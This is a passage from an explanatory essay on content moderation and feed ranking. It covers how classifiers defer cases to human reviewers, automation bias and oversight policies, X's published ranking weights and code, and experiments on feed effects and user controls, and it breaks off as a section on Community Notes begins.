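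Suppose the classifier has a 70% chance of being right about a post in Hausa, and the only available reviewer, who uses a translation tool, has a 55% chance. On a sarcastic post in English, the classifier has an 85% chance and the reviewer 97%. A rule based on the classifier's uncertainty sends the Hausa post to the reviewer first, although that lowers the chance of a correct decision. Learned deferral sends the English post instead, because the reviewer is more likely than the classifier to be right about it.

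*Predict Responsibly* (2017), an early paper on the method, tested it on data from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, with decision-makers who were highly accurate, highly biased or inconsistent. The paper reports higher accuracy than rejection learning at each rate of deferral, and the best models beat both the decision-maker and a classifier working alone. This advantage depends on reviewers behaving roughly as they did in the training data. New staff, a new shift pattern or a tighter time limit would change $H$ without the rejector detecting it.

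Deferral also determines what the machine can learn later. Reviewers label only the posts they receive, so if a classifier confidently removes a harmless type of post, no reviewer will ever correct it. Lykouris and Weng propose sending some posts to reviewers because the labels would be informative, and keeping at most one such post in the queue at a time to limit the extra work for reviewers.

### A million posts

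The following day on an invented platform has 1,000,000 posts, of which 20,000 break the rules.

| | Posts | Violating | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine removes | 12,000 | 11,400 | 600 |
| People review | 30,000 | 6,000 | 24,000 |
| Machine leaves up | 958,000 | 2,600 | 955,400 |

Human reviewers see only 3% of the posts but 30% of the violating ones, and they get the hardest cases. If they wrongly decide one in ten permitted posts and one in ten violating posts, they will remove 2,400 permitted posts, four times as many as the machine removes by mistake. Comparing raw error counts would make the reviewers look careless because it ignores how difficult their cases are.

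Now the company cuts its review capacity to 10,000 posts a day. The queue still receives 30,000, so the company must handle the other 20,000 without review. If reviewers take cases in no particular order, the unreviewed posts include 4,000 violating posts and 16,000 permitted ones. The table assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

| | Violating posts that stay up | Permitted posts that come down |
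|---|---|---|
| 30,000 reviews | 2,600 | 600 |
| 10,000 reviews, the rest stay up | 6,600 | 600 |
| 10,000 reviews, the rest come down | 2,600 | 16,600 |

The default now determines the outcome of 20,000 cases that people used to decide, though the company can still truthfully say that it sends uncertain cases to human review. Removing all these posts does less harm than leaving them up only if missing a post that breaks the rules is more than four times as bad as removing one that doesn't, which might be true of suspected child abuse but probably isn't of rude jokes. In practice, whoever set the default has more authority over these posts than any reviewer, and may have been an engineer deciding what the software should do when a case times out.

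It could also send reviewers the same number of posts but give them less time for each. At 30 seconds a post, 30,000 reviews take 250 hours, which requires about 36 people working seven hours each. At ten seconds a post, 12 people could do it. The number of human decisions would be the same, but each reviewer would know much less about what she was approving.

### Choosing what people see first

Reviewers can start with the posts that score highest. If the 10,000 highest-scoring posts in the queue contain 4,000 of its 6,000 violations, reviewing them first leaves 2,000 violating posts in the remainder, compared with 4,000 if reviewers took 10,000 posts at random. Order matters even if every post is eventually reviewed, because a post does its harm while people are looking at it. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) treats the harm from delay as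 proportional to a post's views, which are hard to predict.

Lykouris and Weng propose replacing the fixed thresholds with a rule that responds to the queue. Their system estimates how much harm the better automatic decision would still do over the post's lifetime, and compares this with the delay that one more case would cause, based on the number of similar posts already waiting. When the queue is long, it sends reviewers only the posts that most need human review. The rule did substantially better in simulations than rules that ignored congestion, though the model assumes that a reviewer always sees a post's true harm. Reviewers are in short supply. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook's figures for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts a month for each reviewer.

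The best evidence on how much review capacity matters comes from Twitter before Elon Musk bought it. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) uses a full day of public tweets from September 2022. Trained native speakers labeled 540,000 of them in eight languages, with three people judging each tweet. About 0.29% were hateful, and roughly 80% of those were still online five months later.

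They then tested whether software could have done the job alone. No threshold gave both high precision (most of what it flags is hateful) and high recall (it flags most of what is hateful). Much of what the best classifiers scored highest was merely offensive, such as swearing that targeted no protected group. GPT-5.1, a language model since replaced by newer ones, caught most of the hateful tweets, but it also flagged a great many innocent ones. Still, about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so the scores were a good guide to where reviewers should look.

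In a simulation, reviewers checked tweets in order of priority, based on each tweet's hate score and early engagement. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, review prevented only 24.5% of exposure to hate on average across six languages. Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated". Preventing 80% of exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

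Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how companies allocate resources, not because of technical limits. The simulation supports this fairly well for text on Twitter in 2022. It is less convincing as a comparison of people with machines, because human labels also served as the right answers, and the annotators agreed with each other only moderately. A newer model may also rank or classify better than the ones they tested.

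### What a suggestion does to the reviewer

Most reviewers see a score, a label or a recommended action along with the post, which can lead to automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), research in aviation and monitoring found that people act on a system's wrong advice and overlook problems it fails to flag. A moderator might remove a harmless post because the software recommended it, or check a video for the nudity that the software flagged and miss the threat in the soundtrack.

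The report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when they had a favourable attitude to AI, and also when correcting it took extra effort. A company could therefore discourage corrections if its review screen takes one click to agree but requires a written explanation to disagree.

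Measuring the bias takes care because a reviewer who approves a wrong removal might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes a cleaner method in which participants judge each case before seeing the advice, and researchers count how often a correct judgment becomes a wrong one. A platform can't use this method if it shows reviewers the score from the start. The study also finds the research on time pressure inconclusive, so rushed reviewers may not always defer more.

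The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used crowdworkers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk on tasks in which they had no stake. All four studies without the bias used experts on work like their own, and the effect was much weaker in similar studies that did find it. Content reviewers fall between these groups. They do the task every day and know the rules, but they often work under the same time pressure that makes crowdworkers careless.

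People can also ignore good advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Stevenson's 2018 finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their old habits.

### Are people and machines better together?

The standard baseline is a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most of today's models existed. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The differences are expressed as Hedges' $g$, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation.

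| Comparison | Hedges' $g$ |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI help than alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was stronger alone. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People were 55% accurate on the reviews alone and 69% with the AI's help, still below the AI alone. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the machine. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made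 no significant difference on average.

These results count in particular against having a person make the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which was the arrangement in over 95% of the systems. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, as a moderation threshold does, and their average was slightly positive but too uncertain to interpret. The results also varied enormously between studies, so the overall average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular review team.

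*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind test of dividing cases between an AI checker and human raters. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI checker, which searched the web, was right 87.7% of the time, and individual raters 75.1%. The researchers then let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and gave people the other 280. On those, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of the raters 71.3%, so the division raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI alone. The gain required several raters per sentence, and it is probably slightly overstated because the researchers picked the confidence threshold on the same sentences that they used to report the result.

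The researchers also varied what the raters saw. Raters shown the AI's verdict with its reasoning or confidence did worse than unaided people in cases where the AI was wrong. Raters shown only search results and quotations did better than unaided people where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate. Dividing the cases between raters and the AI still worked, with 90.3% accuracy. This suggests that a platform would do better to show experienced reviewers the evidence without the AI's verdict or confidence, and to retest what it shows them as they improve.

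An experiment on reporting illegal posts suggests the same. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people in Germany to find the illegal posts in a simulated feed and choose the legal provision that each one broke. A third worked without AI, a third saw one provision suggested by AI with a reason, and the rest saw AI arguments for and against several provisions.

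| Share choosing the right provision | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| AI wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

Plausible mistakes, such as naming a neighbouring provision, did the most damage. If we take the percentages at face value, the arguments are the better design once the AI is wrong in more than about 14% of cases. That break-even point is rough, because the difference when the AI was correct could be due to chance. Participants also took longer with the arguments (a median of 236 seconds against 204) and didn't write better explanations. They were ordinary users, and a moderator with thirty seconds per post would have no time to read arguments on both sides.

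*Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 lay participants judged disputes between shops and customers on Dianping, a Chinese review site. Without assistance, participants tended to shift in the shop's favour when, for instance, one side mentioned a platform rule or offered compensation. Suggestions labelled as AI weakened four of these biases and removed one, but strengthened another and introduced a new one. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, based on real moderators' verdicts, so the experiment shows how good advice affects people who believe it comes from a machine.

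Some reviewers working with an AI do better than either would alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied the checking of court cases and found that the AI was better than unassisted people on every legal requirement. Reviewers who used the AI caught most of its mistakes, and on most requirements they did better than the AI alone. They accepted some wrong advice, but they gained more from the correct advice than they lost. Reviewers can check legal requirements against documents one at a time, which they can seldom do when judging a joke or an insult.

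### Strict machines and flexible people in China

Experiments treat one answer as correct, but on a working platform people may disagree about what the reviewer should achieve. Chinese platforms generally screen posts against keyword lists, and the software either removes a match or passes it to a person, according to ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship*. For *Human–algorithm interactions in platform governance*, Zhao and Zhang (2026) observed the work and interviewed staff inside three large Chinese platforms.

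Researchers found that moderators have to satisfy both the state, which wants political and social security, and the company, which wants traffic and revenue. Leaving up the wrong post may bring an official penalty, while blocking too much loses the company business. To satisfy the government, the platforms train their algorithms to be overly strict at the first screening. Moderators then judge what the software has caught more flexibly, and their corrections lead to changes in both the models and the written guidelines.

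Under the decision rule, the platform treats a miss as a very serious error, so it sets its thresholds low. Reviewers then contribute mainly by unblocking posts. Zhao and Zhang describe the result as more accurate decision-making, but accuracy here means meeting the requirements of both the state and the company. A user whose political post stays blocked might call the same decision a mistake.

Zhao and Zhang's most unusual finding is that the algorithms also influenced the moderators. Staff with different personal preferences came to share an understanding of what both the government and the company wanted, partly through working with the software's decisions. Zhao and Zhang see this as a benefit because it makes the organisation more coherent. It could equally be a kind of automation bias that no error rate would detect, because reviewers would gradually adopt the standard that might be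 used to measure them. Fieldwork can show how moderators reason, but it is less suited to telling these possibilities apart. In *Unpacking platform governance through meaningful human agency* (2025), Zhao and Zhang argue that how people balance competing demands is the key to understanding moderation that outsiders can't observe.

### Can a human reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

Many laws and guidelines permit automated decisions on condition that a person oversees them. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. He cites evidence that people can't reliably perform the required oversight, so the policies offer little protection. An agency can still adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm because a person will check it, and the check draws attention away from whether the agency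 should use the algorithm at all. The reviewer may also end up taking the blame.

Green wrote about governments, but his argument applies easily to a platform that answers complaints about a poor classifier by pointing to its reviewers. He would keep human oversight, but he proposes that an agency first justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and not use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved that justification.

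Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply that oversight can work under the right conditions. They cite cases in which operators did catch automated errors, and they name four things an overseer needs. For a content reviewer, these would mean roughly the following:

- **Causal power**: she can reverse the machine's decision, and the reversal takes effect.
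- **Epistemic access**: she knows the rule, the language and the context, and has some idea of where the classifier tends to fail.
- **Self-control**: she has the time and attention to make her own decision.
- **Fitting intentions**: she wants to catch mistakes, and her employer gives her no reason to let them through.

An "overturn" button provides only the first of these. If the company pays or promotes reviewers for speed, taking the time to disagree carefully hurts their pay or chances of promotion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that productivity targets not harm the careers of reviewers who override the machine, and that training include cases in which the machine is known to be wrong. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that satisfying, meaningful work makes people more likely to have the right intentions. In an experiment about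 a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the outcome.

Green disagrees with Sterz and colleagues less than it first seems. Sterz and colleagues list conditions for good oversight, but the list doesn't show that any particular company meets them. Green objects that policies assume they are met. The twelve reviewers with ten seconds a post probably lack the time and knowledge they need, whatever their contracts allow them to do. It seems reasonable to leave the burden of proof with the organisation that relies on the reviewer, since it sets the pace of work and holds the data.

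### Why an override rate needs an error rate

A company's override rate, the share of the machine's decisions that reviewers overturn, is almost meaningless on its own as evidence that human review works, though it is the easiest figure to offer. Suppose the machine gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and reviewers overturn 20 decisions, an override rate of 2%. Even if every change is right, they have caught only a fifth of the errors.

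| Machine's errors per 1,000 | Decisions overturned | Overturned rightly | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 100 |

The override rate is 2% in every row, even though the reviewers in the top row are perfect and those in the bottom row correct ten mistakes and make ten new ones. In the bottom row, the company pays for 1,000 reviews and gets no improvement. A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because it may come from a bad classifier or from reviewers who distrust a good one.

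To find out which row it is in, a company needs experienced reviewers to judge a random sample of cases again without seeing the machine's suggestion or the earlier decision. The sample has to include decisions that the reviewers approved. In the middle row, all 80 remaining errors are among the 980 approved cases, so a sample of 500 approvals would include about 41 of them, and an audit of only overturned decisions would find none.

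## How recommendation systems decide what is shown, and who sets their goals

A reviewer can keep a post online but does not determine how many people see it. In the invented photograph case, a ranking system determined that, based on a goal managers had chosen. Such a goal takes the form of a formula. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the formula behind its "For You" feed. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) describe X as the first very large platform to release its recommendation code in such detail.

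### How a feed is put together

When someone opens X's For You feed, the system first gathers candidate posts from two main sources, according to the documentation X (2026) released with its code in May. One is a store of recent posts from accounts the person follows. The other is a search among strangers' posts, in which a model turns the person's history and every available post into lists of numbers and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the person's. The system then drops duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen, posts from blocked accounts and posts containing muted words. Another model scores the remaining posts. The system sorts them by score, keeps the top ones and makes a last check for spam, gore and similar material.

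*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code that X released in August 2026, describes a system that gathers a few thousand candidate posts, selects 50 after scoring and displays 35. The other 15 are spares, because the last check will remove some posts. The gathering stage rejects far more posts than scoring does, though scoring gets most of the public attention. A post that would have scored highly can't be shown if the search never retrieved it. Mr. Gates, the wire editor in White's study, could likewise choose only from the stories that reached him.

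### Two posts and a set of weights

The scoring model doesn't judge whether a post is good. It predicts what a particular viewer will do on seeing it, and the system adds up the predictions:

$$S = \sum_a w_a\,p_a$$

Here $p_a$ is the predicted probability that the viewer will take action $a$, such as liking or replying, and $w_a$ is the weight the company gives that action. The system is built to maximise this sum, called the ranking objective.

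Suppose the model makes the following predictions for two posts, and a like always has a weight of 1.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 1 | Score if a reply weighs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

Post A ranks first in one case and post B in the other, with the order changing at a reply weight of 3, even though the posts, the viewer and the predictions stay the same. Whoever sets the weights has therefore made the editorial choice, probably without having read either post. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) likewise treats the predictions as forecasting and the weights as a judgment by the platform. Unlike Mr. Gates, who chose among stories, a person who sets weights chooses among kinds of reaction, and that choice applies to every post and every user.

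In the code that Twitter published in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5. By August 2026, according to Li and Gao, X had cut the reply weight to 5, ten times the weight of a like, as in the right-hand column. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists other weights from the same release, including 5 for a quote post, −31 for blocking the author, −43 for pressing "not interested", −59 for muting and −234 for reporting the post.

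*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. The last figure led to a widespread claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which is therefore wrong, although the arithmetic (234 divided by 0.5) is right. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to have any effect. With the August weights, post A scores 0.10 and post B 0.17, but a predicted 3 in 10,000 chance that a viewer will report post B would make their scores equal. Because these predictions vary by viewer, two people could see the posts in opposite orders even if nobody has reported either.

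X also adjusts the sum to get the final score. It multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75, and the score of an author's second post in the list by 0.625. If both apply to post B, its score falls to about 0.08 and post A leads again. Other platforms also combine engagement with other aims. *Recommended Selves* (2026) distinguishes a core ranking, based on predicted likes, comments and so on, from the full ranking, which usually also includes estimates of whether a post is clickbait or low-quality news. Describing these systems as maximising engagement is therefore a little too simple, but people set the extra terms just as they set the weights.

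### What is a reply worth?

The reply weight shows how hard it is to choose a good goal. Li and Gao classify replies and quote posts as thoughtful, because they take effort, and likes and retweets as instant reactions. They collected tweets about the 2024 American election and compared those with the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of the engagement with tweets that linked to low-credibility sites and 46.4% for high-credibility sites. In a weighted sum, many expected likes can make up for a lack of expected replies.

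Researchers rebuilt the 2023 algorithm in a simulation and found that changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility tweets, and sometimes increased it. A gate, which scales down a post's score unless its predicted replies and quotes reach a threshold, worked better. If the threshold in the example were a reply probability of 0.02, post A would lose part of its score however many likes the model predicted. Choosing to score posts by a sum is therefore also an editorial decision, although the evidence for the gate comes only from a simulation.

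Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein and his colleagues asked 715 X users about their personal values, using a standard list of 19, and compared the posts in their For You feeds with posts from the accounts they followed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a person's values. Epstein's explanation, reported in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, is that people often reply to things that offend them, and that X weights replies heavily although they make up less than 7% of interactions. The effect was larger for Democrats. The researchers don't know why, but one possibility is that X has more right-wing content.

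Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely agreed about the cause. He wrote that the reply predictor had contributed more than anything else to people seeing ragebait, and that the company had known about the effect of angry replies. He added that X had since given friends' posts a "15x boost" on that predictor, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. Engadget's writer hadn't noticed the improvement. The boost also seems smaller than Bier described. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds that the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts between people who follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large.

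The two studies have different implications. If angry replies are common, a gate that selects posts by predicted replies could let through the posts that provoke them. Li and Gao measured the credibility of the linked site, not the tone of the conversation, so their results don't rule this out. A single reply weight can't separate thanks from insults. Someone at the company would have to decide that the model should predict friendly and hostile replies separately, and then how much weight to give each.

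### From hand-set rules to learned ranking

The 2023 ranker was already a neural network, but it used several thousand features describing the user, the author and the tweet. In 2025 X extended its use of Grok, its own LLM, to moderation, annotation and ranking. PPC Land (2026) reports that X published new code in January 2026, after Elon Musk, its owner, promised an update every four weeks. By May, X claimed to have eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". X adapted its current ranker from an early version of Grok. The ranker is a transformer, the type of neural network that underlies LLMs.

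According to X, this ranker uses a person's history of likes, replies and shares to estimate what that person will do next. Nobody instructs it in words to find important or accurate posts, so the word "Grok" may give the wrong impression of how it works. Separate models examine the content, for instance to recognise spam or sort posts by subject.

LinkedIn has made a similar change. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that learns from the sequence of a member's actions. In tests against the previous ranker, it raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%. LinkedIn also tried rankers based on LLMs, but this one offered the best mix of results and efficiency. People also set the goal through these tests, because if a company adopts whichever version increases time spent,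 time spent becomes part of the objective, whatever the weights are.

Machine learning has replaced many small rules about what interests users, but people still have a good deal to set. The figures in the table come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and describe the August 2026 code.

| Decision | What the models estimate | What people set |
|---|---|---|
| Which posts to consider | Which strangers' posts match a person's history | The sources to search and the age limits |
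| What each post scores | The chances of about sixty reactions | Which reactions to predict, and the weight of each |
| How much variety to allow | How similar two posts are | The discounts for strangers and repeated authors, and a setting of 0.65 that trades variety against score |
| Whether new authors get a chance | Little, in the default mode | A route to about position 15 for one post from an author with under 1,000 followers |
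| Whether to hide a post | How likely it is to be spam or break a rule | What follows from each label, with stricter rules for strangers' posts |

Outsiders can check only part of this. Bekavac and Mayer audited the 2025 release by starting from the finished timeline and tracing each decision back to what produced it. They found 13 dead ends, where code in use depended on something X hadn't published. In the mildest cases the logic was visible but the numbers might differ in practice, as with the 0.75 discount for strangers. They could see the system request Grok's annotations but not how Grok produced them. An internal list of "evergreen" posts appeared only as a name. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

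X filled some of these gaps in August 2026 by releasing the weights. According to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, it withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, so that spammers couldn't study them. Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the published code, and a learned model is hard to interpret even with its code. Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* quotes the researcher Gregor Wiedemann, who considers the transformer-based version less transparent than it looks. In his reading, earlier versions openly revealed preferences for Musk's posts. If a model had learned the same preference, readers couldn't find it in any line of code.

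Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said the company would consider code changes proposed by outsiders. X still decides whether to accept them, and it often changes the weights in its ranking algorithm. A user named Mick, who has followed the releases with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" rose from 43.2 in August to 55.72 some months later. He told his readers that it now "costs more". But the weight of a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to 79. Announcements about a single weight are easy to misread because only the ratios between weights affect the ranking.

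### Feedback loops

A recommender learns from people's reactions to posts that it selected for them. As a crude example, suppose a man replies to 3% of the posts that anger him and 1% of all others. Each day, the system divides his feed between the two kinds in proportion to the replies each drew the day before. If the split is equal on the first day, posts that anger him make up 75% of his feed on the second, 90% on the third and 96% on the fourth, even though his reply rates stay the same.

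Real systems avoid this mistake by estimating the chance of a reply each time they show a post, instead of counting replies. But other loops exist, and a recommender may never correct a wrong prediction about posts it doesn't show, much like a classifier whose confident removals no reviewer checks. X's route for little-known authors partly remedies this by producing some evidence about posts that would otherwise get none.

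People also change which accounts they follow in response to what they see. Someone who follows an activist after seeing a recommended post will from then on get that activist's posts under "accounts you follow", without the 0.75 discount on original posts. The later posts are in a sense the user's free choice, though the user made that choice after seeing a recommendation.

People who post also adapt to the ranking. If replies count for a lot, some will write posts that beg for them. Mick reports that X now labels posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's published description of the reply label, the ranking will not count predicted replies to such a post, though Mick couldn't confirm that this rule was active. Either way, X now uses one model to correct behaviour that another part of its formula encouraged.

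### Experiments on real feeds

To learn how a feed affects the people who read it, researchers have to change some users' feeds and leave others unchanged, because the studies of weights can't show those effects.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest large experiment, which in 2023 randomly assigned active American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted political opinions in a conservative direction. Users who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, according to the passage quoted in a blog post with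 the same title as the paper.

Switching X's algorithm off had little effect. The University of St.Gallen explains that people had begun to follow conservative activists while using the algorithm and kept following them afterwards, so these activists' posts still appeared in their chronological feeds. This may also explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no political effects. Those experiments only tested switching the algorithm off for people who had already been using it, not switching it on.

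The experiment found no effect on which party people identified with. Because it compared one whole feed with another, it can't show which component caused the shift, and X has since replaced both the model and the weights. It also doesn't show that anyone at X intended the result. If activists' posts drew more reactions, a formula that rewards reactions could have ranked those posts higher without anyone choosing a political direction. X still chose the formula and was able to measure its effects.

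In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared posts that Twitter's algorithm selected for 806 users in February 2023 with posts those users would have seen in chronological order, and asked the users about both. Of the political posts the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% showed hostility to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of the chronological ones. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected.

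The researchers then ranked the posts by the users' stated preferences. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have strengthened echo chambers, since people tended to favour their own side. Setting the objective by asking people what they want is therefore still an editorial choice, though arguably a more defensible one than the choice it replaces.

*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether changing the order of posts affects how people feel about the opposing party. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that rearranged their X feeds for ten days. An LLM scored posts for hostility towards political opponents and for antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved such posts down for some people and up for others. On a scale of 0 to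 100, seeing less of this material made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party, and seeing more made them feel about two points colder. The difference is small, but it came from a short, one-time change to the order of posts. The study doesn't show how long the effect would last.

The experiment is also unusual in that the researchers chose the new objective and implemented it without needing X's cooperation. X still controlled which posts could appear, since the extension could only reorder the posts that X's servers had sent.

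### Editorial values in news recommenders

News organisations have little say in how platforms rank their work. In the X experiment, the algorithm demoted posts from traditional news outlets, according to Nature Asia. But on its own site or app, a newsroom can build its judgment into the score. Editors at Swedish Radio, the public broadcaster, grade news items for general news value and for how well they meet the broadcaster's own standards, and software uses the grades to order the items.

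A simple version of such a score, invented here for illustration, adds an editor's grade $v$ to the predicted chance of a click:

$$S = p_{\text{click}} + \lambda v$$

Suppose a recommender scores each story by adding its chance of a click to $\lambda$ times a grade from the editors. A story about the city budget has a 4% chance of a click and a grade of 0.9, while a story about a celebrity's divorce has a 12% chance and a grade of 0.2. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the divorce story ranks first, by 0.14 to 0.13. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the budget story ranks first, by 0.22 to 0.16. The editors can grade every story carefully and still have little influence over what is shown, because whoever sets $\lambda$ decides how much their grades count. In many newsrooms that could easily be a product manager. If the organisation then judges its recommender by clicks, the grades will seem to hurt its performance,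 and somebody will be tempted to lower $\lambda$.

A grade for a single story can't express the many values that depend on the whole set of stories shown. In *Recommenders with a Mission*, Vrijenhoek, Kaya and colleagues (2021) propose five measures of the diversity of a set of recommendations, including how much different readers' stories overlap and how often minority voices appear. They argue that the right level of diversity depends on what one thinks news is for. Whether two neighbours see different stories matters little if readers should mainly pursue their own interests, but a great deal if citizens need a common set of facts to argue about. Measurement can't settle what news is for, so an editor has to decide that before an engineer can build the decision into the system.

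It is easier to show that adding editorial values to a news recommender changes which stories readers see than to show that it leaves them better informed. Newsrooms add these values because they don't trust clicks to measure them, so clicks can't show whether readers are better informed.

### Giving users the controls

The alternative is to let readers set the goals themselves. Muting and blocking are among the oldest and firmest controls for this. When a person mutes a word or blocks an account on X, the system removes the matching posts before it scores anything, so they stay hidden even if the person would have been likely to reply to them.

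A "not interested" button is much weaker, because the system uses the click as evidence for its next predictions. When Twitter first published its formula, the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the high weight on negative feedback because it meant people could improve their feeds by training the algorithm on what they didn't want, but added that more explicit controls would be far better.

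The largest test of such buttons, on YouTube, supports the second point more than the first. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation recruited 22,722 people who installed a browser extension with a button for rejecting a video. For each person, the button sent YouTube one particular kind of feedback or, in a control group, none. Compared with the control group, "not interested" prevented 11% of unwanted recommendations and "dislike" 12%. Removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, and "don't recommend channel" 43%. The command that named a definite thing to exclude worked best, though it still failed more often than not. (Mozilla counted a recommendation as unwanted if it resembled a video the person had rejected, so some of these failures may be videos that the person would have been happy to see.)

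People who choose a whole feed don't have to train anything. Bluesky, a smaller network, lets people subscribe to feeds that other users have built. On X, people can switch to a feed of the accounts they follow, but the company can change how that feed works. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) cites press reports that X began ranking this Following feed by algorithm too in November 2025. Anyone who had chosen it to avoid ranking would have lost that benefit. The experiment on X also suggests that even a chronological feed would keep showing accounts that the algorithm had introduced.

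The same list includes newer tools, such as Instagram's "Your Algorithm", which gives people more control over the short videos they see, and an AI app for customising feeds on Bluesky. Instructions in ordinary language are easy to give, but someone or something still has to interpret them. If a user asks for less politics, the system has to decide whether that covers a notice about where to vote, or a friend's post about losing a job in government cuts. The company that writes the model's instructions settles many of these questions in advance.

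Third-party rankers go further by having someone other than the platform interpret the request. Epstein's team built a browser extension that rearranges a feed according to values the user selects. He warns that it could produce feeds that merely echo people's tastes, much as Milli and colleagues found with stated preferences. Such extensions also generally work on websites but not in the phone apps where many people read their feeds.

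The reranking experiment shows that these tools can change both the feed and, slightly, how people feel. It doesn't show that people would use them, because the researchers recruited the participants and chose the ranking for them. Platforms publish little about how many people change their settings, and they have a commercial reason not to promote some of the alternatives, given that X's algorithmic feed increased engagement. X's new tool, "Under the Hood", lets a randomly selected group of users see whether labels may be limiting the reach of their posts, and download the labels. As Kumari and Slashdot describe the tool, it offers no way to change the ranking.

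## Community Notes, Wikipedia and other systems run jointly by users and software

Users of X largely decide which corrections appear under posts, though they have little say in how the posts are ranked. Community Notes, which began as a pilot in January 2021, lets volunteers called contributors propose short notes that add context to a post. Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm combines the ratings and picks the notes shown to everyone on X.

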